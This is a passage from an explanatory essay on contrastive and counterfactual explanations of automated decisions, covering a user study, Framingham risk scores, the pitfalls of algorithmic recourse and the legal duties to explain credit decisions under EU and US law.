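| Predicted foil against random foil | 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.50 | no (p = 0.09) |
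| Predicted foil against own choice as foil | 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.43 | no |

The correction makes it harder for a difference to count as significant, because one of the eight comparisons could easily show a large difference by chance.

The comparisons with the group that had no AI help probably overstate the benefit of that help a little. The researchers removed participants who got less than 20% right, or who chose the same exercise more than half the time, from the groups with AI help but not from the group without it. This doesn't affect the comparisons between formats, because the same rule applied to all the groups with AI help.

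#### Did the foil make the difference?

The main result is that contrastive explanations with a predicted foil taught people more than unilateral ones. This fits the idea that an explanation should address the mistake a person is likely to make. Someone who reads that many people would choose resistance training, and why it is second best, learns to avoid that tempting answer next time.

If that is the reason, people should learn more from a good foil than from a bad one. The evidence for this is weaker, since the predicted foil's 6-point advantage over the random foil was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that their random foils were too reasonable, because most of the seven exercises suit most people in some respect. They expect a larger difference in medicine, where a random treatment for a sick patient would often be absurd. The program also presented both foils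 as the choice of many people, which was often untrue of the random one. Some of the random foil's disadvantage may therefore have come from misleading people about what others think.

The people who chose first learned no more than those who saw a predicted foil, and not significantly more than those who read unilateral explanations, even though the program could use their own choice as the foil and didn't have to guess it. One reason may be that some of their explanations weren't contrastive. When a participant's choice matched the suggestion, the program had nothing to contrast it with and gave a unilateral explanation instead. These participants also felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than those who saw a contrastive explanation before deciding, perhaps because it can be unpleasant to be told why one's answer is inferior.

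The experiment provides stronger evidence for combining a contrastive explanation with a predicted foil than for any single part of that combination. People who saw a contrast with a random foil reached 41%, only 2 points above the unilateral group. If contrast alone explained the improvement, that gap should have been larger.

How people felt was again a poor guide to how much they had learned. Among participants who had help, those who felt more competent had learned no more than the others, and those who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less.

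People who readily consider opposing views, according to a questionnaire, gained more from predicted foils than people who don't. They scored 52% afterwards, compared with 42% for the others. If this result holds up, contrastive explanations may be least useful to the people most inclined to stick with their first answer.

#### When the suggestion is wrong

The computer's suggestions were deliberately wrong in 4 of the 14 cases. In those cases, it suggested the mistake that untrained people were most likely to make instead of the best exercise, and the foil was another wrong answer. Participants with help were then right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for those without help. Those with help accepted the wrong suggestion more than half the time in every condition, including 58% of the time with a predicted foil and the same with a unilateral explanation.

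Contrastive explanations therefore didn't protect people from bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues point out that both exercises in such an explanation were wrong and the foil was worse, so comparing them could only make the suggestion look good. A fairer test would include cases where the foil is the right answer. They also expected that choosing first would make people more resistant to bad advice, as it had in earlier experiments with unilateral explanations, but it didn't, perhaps because a direct argument against a person's own answer is more persuasive.

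Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right in 10 of the 14 cases (71%), but no group reached 60%. People rejected correct suggestions and accepted wrong ones, and no format helped them tell the two apart.

### From exercise plans to risk scores

Buçinca and colleagues designed their task to resemble choosing a treatment, with several options and competing considerations. They expect contrastive explanations to be most useful for such choices, and less useful when there are only two possible results. If a score can only be "high" or "not high", everyone has the same foil, so there is no need to predict it. With three categories, there is slightly more to gain, because a patient with good cholesterol may have expected "low" and another patient "moderate".

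Predicting which reasons patients expect might help more than predicting which risk category they expect. If a clinic asked patients to guess what adds most to their risk and most of them named cholesterol, its letter to the 57-year-old man could say that his cholesterol adds 2 points and his smoking adds 4. This would extend the idea of anticipating misconceptions to a points table, though none of these experiments tested it.

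The participants in the newer experiments were mostly online workers judging other people's exercise plans, pensions or houses, and none was making a decision about their own heart. Buçinca and colleagues cite interviews and design work by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians wanted a system to explain why its suggestion differed from the accepted standard of care. In medicine, a guideline could therefore serve as the foil. This is evidence of what clinicians want, but it doesn't show whether they would decide better. Buçinca and colleagues also note that experts often rely on AI much as other people do, but they don't know whether experts would learn from it about their own field.

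Doctors and patients would also need different tests. Doctors see many scores and could learn from the explanations over months, but the participants here were tested minutes after the last explanation. Because a patient sees only one score, a useful experiment would check whether patients can say afterwards what made their risk high, and whether they choose a change that would lower it.

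## When does a contrastive explanation mislead?

A contrastive explanation can be true of the model and still give a person false beliefs. "You would have been at moderate risk if you didn't smoke" describes the points table's result for a different input. The man of 57 will probably hear it as advice and expect his next result to be moderate if he stops smoking. Advice requires knowing what causes what, among other things, but as Wachter and colleagues point out, statements like this one describe only what the model "believes", and anyone can make them without that knowledge.

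Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions that people make when they use these explanations as guidance:

- A change in a feature corresponds to an action that the person can take.
- Designers can put different features on one scale by looking only at how their values are spread in the training data.
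- The explanation can ignore the rest of the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, each feature pushes the output in only one direction, and there are only two possible results.

Any of these can fail, and a person who has only a letter usually can't tell.

### One answer out of many

There are four contrastive explanations for why the man's risk is "high" rather than "moderate". If the clinic's letter mentions only smoking, he may conclude that his blood pressure made no difference. He also doesn't learn which other factors must not get worse. If his cholesterol rose from 210 to 240 while he was giving up smoking, he would have 15 points instead of 14 and still be "high". Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem in lending. A bank tells an applicant to raise her income and reduce her debt but doesn't mention that her length of employment counts too. She finds a better-paid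 job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and the bank may refuse her again.

Which explanation a person gets can depend on the scale used to compare changes. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. One lender's data make $5,000 equivalent to a year, so $8,000 counts as 1.6 years and the lender reports the extra year as the smaller change. Another lender's data make $10,000 equivalent to a year, so it reports the extra income instead. Both explanations are true, but neither scale reflects how hard the changes would be for her.

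Whoever gives the explanation also chooses the foil. Banks decide on an interest rate as well as on whether to lend, so an applicant who wants a cheap loan may be told how to qualify for an expensive one without learning that a cheaper one exists. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could base the explanation on whichever rate earns it the most.

One remedy is to measure distance by the effort a change would take. But effort differs from person to person, and to estimate it the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender has to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices. They suggest lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest is worth exploring.

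Giving the applicant several different answers avoids the intrusion, because she can pick the one that suits her. Wachter and colleagues argue that a set like this is often more informative than the single closest counterfactual. It does create a risk for the lender, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model. A clinic that uses a published points table does not face this risk.

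A list of alternatives still gives only one kind of information. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes reasons that are sufficient for a different result from reasons that are necessary for it, and finds that nearly all existing programs produce a single type of sufficient reason. For the man of 57, no single feature is necessary, since he could be rated moderate without changing that feature. Saying so would correct the impression that his result depends entirely on his smoking.

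### When one change brings others with it

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. One applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, which gives $200,000. A search that changes one feature at a time will give $100,000 as the salary she needs. But if people in her position save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her savings, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is $225,000. In that case she needs a raise of $10,000 rather than $25,000, and the explanation overstates it because the search ignores the effect of salary on savings.

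A contrastive explanation can also overstate the benefit of a change. Suppose a farming team is told that its rice would have yielded more at a higher altitude. But moving the paddy 100 metres uphill also makes it about 1°C colder, so the predicted yield may not improve at all.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation is sure to produce the changed input only if the features the person changes affect no other features. They propose searching over actions instead of inputs:

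$$\min_{A}\; \text{cost}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_A) \neq h(x)$$

Here $h$ is the model's decision, $x$ the person's real features, and $x_A$ the features after action $A$ has had all its effects, including indirect ones.

The points table contains a dependency of this kind, because total cholesterol includes HDL. One of the man's explanations was that he would be at moderate risk with a total cholesterol of 159 and an HDL of 60. For his total to fall by 51 while his HDL rises by 13, the rest of his cholesterol has to fall by 64, from 163 to 99, which is a larger drop than either reading shows.

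Calculating indirect effects requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it affects. Data alone seldom determine which graph is correct. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant for whom it is unclear from the data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder action, which changes both savings and debt, works under both.

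The more graphs fit the data, the harder it is to find an action that works under all of them, and for some people there is none. Li and colleagues therefore tried accepting actions that work under only some of the graphs. In a simulation with 1,000 people, this relaxed rule raised the number who received a recommendation from 341 to 436. But the number whose recommendation would have changed the decision fell from 251 to 184, so the share of recommendations that worked fell from 74% to 42%. The relaxed rule allows easier actions, so even people who already had a reliable recommendation may get a less reliable one. At least in this simulation, a bank would have done better to keep the strict rule and tell more people that it had no advice for them.

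Even the right causal graph doesn't determine whether an action will work for a particular person. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) construct two models that fit the same data but make different predictions for individuals. Suppose a course raises exam scores by 1 point on average, the pass mark is 1, and a student who didn't take the course scored −0.5. In one model, whatever held her back stays the same, so she would score 0.5 after the course and fail again. In the other, the students who would do worst without the course gain the most from it, and she would score 1.5. The two models predict the same distribution of scores for students who took the course, and the same distribution for those who didn't, so comparing the two groups can't show which model is right.

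A student who retakes an exam does so on a different day, with a different amount of sleep and stress. Plečko and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that the second attempt happens under the same conditions as the first. They show how to learn the effects of an action from data on the same people before and after it. A bank could collect such data from applicants who reapply, but it would have none on those who gave up.

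### A lower score without a lower risk

With an HDL of 60, the 57-year-old would have had 16 points and a risk of 25.3% instead of more than 30%. That explanation is correct, but it doesn't show that raising his HDL would make a heart attack less likely. *Atherosclerosis Residual Lipid Risk* recounts that low HDL was associated with cardiovascular death in the Framingham data, which is enough to make HDL useful for prediction. Advice to raise it would be useful only if low HDL also caused heart attacks.

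Two trials tested whether raising HDL with niacin, a form of vitamin B3, prevents cardiovascular events. *HDL Function Versus Small Dense LDL* reports that HDL rose from about 35 to 42 in AIM-HIGH patients who took niacin, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the drug was not preventing cardiovascular events. The HPS2-THRIVE trial gave niacin with a second drug and also found no significant reduction in these events. *Dynamics of HDL-Cholesterol Following a Post-Myocardial Infarction Cardiac Rehabilitation Program* lists 3,414 participants in AIM-HIGH and 25,673 in HPS2-THRIVE.

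Another group of drugs, the CETP inhibitors, raises HDL much more by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of it. The first, torcetrapib, increased the risk of cardiovascular events by 25%, perhaps because it also raised blood pressure. *Novel Approaches to Lipid Management* reports that two others, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, also failed.

Anacetrapib did better in a trial with more than 30,000 patients, described in *Unravelling HDL*. It raised HDL by 104% compared with a placebo and reduced cardiovascular events by 9%. An increase of that size would take the man's HDL from 47 to about 96. But the drug also lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 18%, and *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy* attributes the benefit to the fall in cholesterol other than HDL. A meta-analysis, *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular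 Outcomes*, associates the whole group of drugs with fewer events and deaths, but it can't show that HDL is responsible, since the drugs change other things too.

Many of these patients already had heart disease and were taking statins, so the trials don't directly test a man like ours. But genetic studies comparing people who inherited different HDL levels have also cast doubt on the idea that raising HDL lowers risk. A doctor can reasonably tell him that his HDL explains part of his score, but not that he should take a drug to raise it.

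Contrastive explanations can mislead more seriously when they involve blood-pressure medicine. Bezerra and colleagues report that "treatment" appeared among the features to change in 31.3% of their contrastive explanations for the Framingham tables. A doctor might read such an explanation as advice to start treatment. But in the men's table, a man who takes medicine gets 2 points more than an untreated man with the same reading, so the only change to treatment that lowers his score is stopping it. A man whose treated reading is 125 gets 2 points for it. If he stops taking the medicine and his blood pressure rises to 135, he gets 1 point, so his score improves even though his blood pressure is worse. The extra points presumably reflect a history of high blood pressure in men who need medicine, not any harm from the medicine.

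In lending, people can deliberately exploit the same gap. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. The score goes up, but the person is no more likely to repay a loan.

The obvious remedy is to recommend only changes that improve the outcome itself. Avasarala and colleagues credit König and colleagues with proposing a method for this in 2023. The method requires knowing what causes the outcome and how the features affect each other, and that knowledge can be expensive to get, as the history of HDL shows. A clinic can at least limit its letters to changes that doctors already have good evidence for, such as giving up smoking.

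### Changes that exploit a quirk

A search for the smallest change tends to find places where the model's output changes sharply, and some of these are accidents of how people built the model. Take a man with 15 points and an HDL of 49. If his HDL were 50, he would have 14 points and be at moderate risk. Two blood tests of the same man could easily differ by that much. The score changes at 50 only because the table divides the readings into ranges, not because anything special happens in the body at that level.

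In a more complicated model, the quirk may lie where there were no training data. Suppose a bank refuses a 24-year-old who has been in her job for two years, and the search finds that twelve years would have been enough. She would have had to start the job at 12. The training data included no applicant like that, so the model's output for one is a guess.

Designers can prevent this by penalising or forbidding inputs that don't resemble real cases. Spooner and colleagues list closeness to the data among the standard requirements for counterfactual explanations, though their own program doesn't enforce it. The restriction usually makes the change larger, since the nearest input may no longer qualify. It can also add changes that only make the person more typical, as it did for Navas-Palencia's credit applicant. It disadvantages people in unusual circumstances most, because few real cases are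 close to theirs.

A realistic input may still be unreachable. Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausible inputs from feasible ones. A 57-year-old man who has never smoked is a plausible patient, but a smoker of the same age can't become someone who has never smoked. He can only become a former smoker, and the points table has no separate row for former smokers.

A contrastive explanation can also mislead when more of something helps only up to a point. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours applicants with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. An applicant who learns that three years would have been enough may wait five to be safe, and the bank will refuse her again. The Framingham table can't cause this problem, because the points move in only one direction as each reading increases. Designers of other models can impose the same restriction, though it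 may make them less accurate.

Giving a range instead of a single value would also help her, because "between two and four years" shows her where to stop. But the program then has to check that every value in the range works, and if the explanation gives ranges for several features, that every combination works too. This is easy with a points table, but with a neural network it is much harder than testing a single changed input. A range also doesn't account for features that affect each other. Röber and colleagues found some benefit for people who saw ranges, but no significant advantage over single values.

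### Explanations that go out of date

A person needs time to act on an explanation, and both the person and the model may change in the meantime. If the 57-year-old stops smoking this year and nothing else changes, he will have 14 points and be at moderate risk. If he takes until he is 60, he will get 11 points for age instead of 10, for a total of 15. "You would be moderate if you didn't smoke" will then no longer be true, even if the clinic hasn't changed the scoring table.

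Banks routinely retrain their scoring models, for instance after a recession, and explanations can themselves make retraining necessary. If a bank's letters explaining its decisions lead thousands of applicants to open extra credit cards, the number of cards stops predicting who repays. The bank then retrains the model, and the advice no longer works for applicants who follow it later.

Avasarala and colleagues analyse this cycle for models that are weighted sums. They look for a stable model, one that the bank would get again if it retrained on the people who had acted on its advice. They prove that repeated retraining brings the bank close to such a model if people don't respond too strongly to the advice. In their experiments on credit data, taking causes into account produced models that gave people less reason to game the score. They assume that the bank knows the causal graph, which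 Li and colleagues have shown is a demanding assumption.

A simpler remedy is to recommend a larger change than the model currently requires, so that it still works if the model shifts slightly. The drawback is that the person has to do more. If the clinic wanted the man to end up at 12 points instead of 14, giving up smoking would no longer be enough. He would also need, for example, an HDL of 60, which would bring back the doubts about HDL.

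Wachter and colleagues propose treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant makes the change it describes, the bank should approve the loan, even if it has since replaced the model. An expiry date would limit the bank's exposure and tell the applicant how long she has. The bank would still have to lend to some people its new model rates as bad risks. This might put useful pressure on the bank, because it would lose the most on advice that raised scores without making people more likely to repay.

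A clinic can't promise a patient a moderate risk of heart disease, but it can date the explanation, name the version of the risk table and mention the patient's birthday.

### Explanations that only look fair

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) considers a model owner who, unlike anyone in the cases so far, intends to mislead. Auditors sometimes check a model for discrimination by comparing how much men and women would have to change, on average, to get a loan. If the averages are about equal, the model passes.

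Slack and colleagues showed that someone can train a model to pass this check while giving one group a much easier route. This works because step-by-step searches can get stuck before they find the smallest change that would alter the decision. For the real inputs, the search finds equally large changes for both groups. After a tiny adjustment to the favoured group's inputs, such as half a year of age, it finds much smaller changes for that group. In tests on loan and violent crime data, the favoured group's changes became 2 to 20 times smaller, and the models were as accurate as before.

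They also found that three partial defences made the explanations more robust: starting the search from randomly varied points, letting it change fewer features and using a simpler model. An exact search, like those for points tables and scorecards, isn't vulnerable to this particular trick because it can't get stuck. An auditor who has only a step-by-step search can alter each applicant's inputs slightly and check whether the answers for one group get much closer.

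Such a test is harder to interpret since Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can always give recommendations that are both helpful and stable. Recommendations will therefore sometimes jump suddenly even for models that weren't built to mislead. An auditor should worry when the jumps consistently favour one group.

Equal distances can also conceal unintended unfairness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that an audit that takes causes into account may find that groups differ in which actions are open to them. Two applicants may both need $5,000 more income, but if only one of them can work longer hours, the explanation is useful only to that applicant. An audit that measures only the distance between inputs will count them as equal.

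## What form of explanation does the law ask for?

Companies often explain a refusal only because the law requires it. Legislators and judges don't use the terms "contrastive" and "selected", but their wording tends to favour one kind of explanation or the other. Most of these rules concern credit and contracts, so much of what follows uses a loan applicant as the example instead of the 57-year-old patient.

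### Who owes an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has consented. Even then, the person can usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

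Credit scores fit this scheme badly, because one company often computes the score and another acts on it. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a German consumer who was refused credit because of his score and asked about the logic behind it. SCHUFA, the agency that had produced the score, told him roughly how its scoring worked but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score, so if SCHUFA was right, neither company had to give him a useful explanation.

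The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), which held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The agency therefore has to explain. But the ruling didn't settle how much the agency has to tell people, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out.

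A doctor who treats the Framingham total as one consideration among several makes the decision herself, so Article 22 probably doesn't cover her decision. It would much more clearly cover a life insurer's decision to refuse customers because of the same score.

### Formulas and different data

The Court turned to the content of the explanation in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

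Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025), she could require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would be the most complete explanation, but neither is enough because most people could not understand it. The Framingham table is a borderline case because it is the whole formula, but a patient can add it up.

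The Court also suggested that, for a profile like this one, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and it is the clearest support for contrastive explanations in EU law so far.

The judges described an answer that a national court could accept, but they didn't require companies to give it. They also didn't specify which data to vary, how many alternatives to offer or which other result to use as the foil, so a company can choose among several true answers.

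A contrastive answer may also be too short, because it may name only one piece of the customer's personal data. The Court wanted her to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. If a company has recorded the wrong length of employment for an applicant, a letter that mentions only her income gives her no reason to check the rest of her data. The safest reading is that a company should list the data it used and then add the contrast.

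Trade secrets don't excuse a company from answering. According to Thomas Helbing's summary of the case, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company gives the disputed information confidentially to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right. Contrastive explanations make such disputes less likely because each one, on its own, reveals little about the model.

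### "The main elements of the decision"

The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions. The EU's AI Act adds a right for people whose case a human decides with a model's help. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, which reproduces the text in force since July 2026, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

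The right covers most of the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, including credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions.

The word "main" means that an explanation must be selective, but the article does not specify how to choose the main elements or how many there should be. The elements must also be those "of the decision", which may rest on more than the score. Suppose a loan officer sees a poor score, looks at the file and refuses the loan because the applicant's employer is about to close. The score's largest feature attributions would not explain that refusal, however accurate they were. The bank would have to give the officer's reason and say what part the score played.

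The European consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations to cover much more than "main elements". In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it lists what they should contain, including the purpose of the system, the specific data used, any other inputs, and how the company used the information to reach the outcome. These details would help people discover a violation of their rights, but this is a lobbying position, and a bank could plausibly reply that "main elements" means something shorter.

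### Did the 2026 amendment postpone Article 86?

Article 86 of the AI Act formally kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. For the uses in Annex III, the postponed sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

Nobody can use Article 86 in practice yet, because no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rule in Chapter III, Section 1 applies. When the European Commission presented its proposal to national governments, its slides, *Omnibus VII* (2025), gave Article 86 as an example of a rule that may already apply but has no practical effect. The final regulation has the same structure, so the same reasoning holds. An applicant whom a bank refuses today has to rely on the GDPR or on national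 law.

Some applicants will have to wait beyond December 2027 for an explanation. The Act covers a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. On that wording, a private bank that starts using a scoring model in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may never have to provide an Article 86 explanation for it. Banks retrain their models often, and lawyers will probably argue about whether retraining counts as a significant change.

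### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The statement must "indicate the principal reason(s)", according to a passage of the regulation quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a BankersOnline forum thread for bankers. The passage also rules out telling applicants merely that they failed to achieve a qualifying score, which would be a placebic explanation.

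In its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. It offers no evidence for that number. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A lender therefore can't choose reasons because they sound sensible, as a panel of ordinary people might if asked to pick them.

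The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence." The notice therefore gives the applicant causes but no contrast, so she has to guess how much longer she would have needed to live at her address.

### Two comparisons, two sets of reasons

To find the principal reasons, a lender has to compare the applicant with other applicants. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

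These comparison groups are baselines, and the choice can change every reason in the letter. Take an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 60 and an applicant who scores 46:

| Feature | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 18 | 28 | 10 | 23 | 5 |
| Share of credit in use | 10 | 15 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 7 | 1 | 20 | 14 |
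| Income | 12 | 11 | −1 | 19 | 7 |
| Total | 46 | 61 | 15 | 74 | 28 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces "past payments" and "share of credit in use", while the second produces "length of credit history" and "income". The two letters share no reasons, although they describe the same applicant and the same 46 points.

The averages differ because the applicants who just pass at this lender are mostly young people with modest incomes and short credit histories. They pass because they pay on time and use little of their available credit. Our applicant has a similar income and credit history but has paid late. Most other applicants are older and better off, so compared with everyone, she stands out for her short history and low income.

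The first method explains why she was refused rather than narrowly accepted, which is probably what she wants to know. If her values for both features it names matched those of the people who just passed, she would gain 15 points and score 61. The second method explains why her score is lower than most people's. Its first reason has some use, because a credit history of average length would bring her to exactly 60, but she can get one only by waiting.

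In effect, the lender computes a feature attribution, keeps the largest items and leaves out the numbers. The result is a selected explanation with an unstated foil, because the lender doesn't have to name the comparison group in the letter.

The ban on leaving out a principal reason protects applicants less than it seems to, because which reasons count as "principal" depends on the method. A lender that would rather not mention income could choose the first method and still comply. Barocas and colleagues' doubts about treating contrastive explanations as advice also apply to principal reasons, from which the applicant doesn't even learn how large a change she needs.

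Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit score from a reporting agency must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the score. A Federal Reserve notice limits the list to four factors, or five if the number of recent enquiries about the person's credit is a key factor. These factors explain the agency's score, while the lender's reasons explain the refusal. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender can't substitute one list for the other.

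### Lenders that can't explain their models

The methods in the commentary suit scorecards, where every feature has its own points. With a neural network, a lender first has to estimate each feature's contribution to the score. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that explanations computed afterwards only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check that they are accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues raised a similar objection to LIME.

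A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the bureau's own sample form, a checklist of common reasons. A lender must not tick the nearest box if the real reason is different or more specific. If it lowered someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would generally be too vague.

Circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the regulation, so a lender should check that a circular is still in effect before relying on it. Withdrawing one would remove the bureau's interpretation but not the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

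### State laws

Minnesota's consumer privacy act, in effect since July 2025, comes closest to requiring a contrastive explanation. When a company uses profiling to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the consumer can ask why the profiling led to that decision. If feasible, the company must also say what the consumer might have done to get a different decision, and what they might do to get one in future. The second of these answers is recourse, and it can differ from the first because a consumer can't go back and undo, say, a missed payment. The act exempts many banks and much of the data that federal credit law already covers, so it will mainly affect decisions other than credit.

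Colorado's 2024 AI law instead called for a selected explanation, a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and how much the AI system contributed. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before its main duties had taken effect, so the 2024 wording shows what they originally wanted but may not match what a company in Colorado must send today.

### Selection, contrast or neither

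The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | What the person can ask for | Format |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Open, though a contrast may be enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Selected, with no rule for selecting |
| Regulation B | The principal reasons | Selected, by comparison with a group |
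| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The key factors that lowered the score | Selected, usually four at most |
| Minnesota's privacy act | The reason, and what could have changed or could still change the decision | Contrastive, with recourse, if feasible |

None of these laws requires a number for every feature. A lender that follows the commentary on Regulation B has to calculate those numbers anyway. An applicant who received them and the comparison group could see how the lender picked its reasons.
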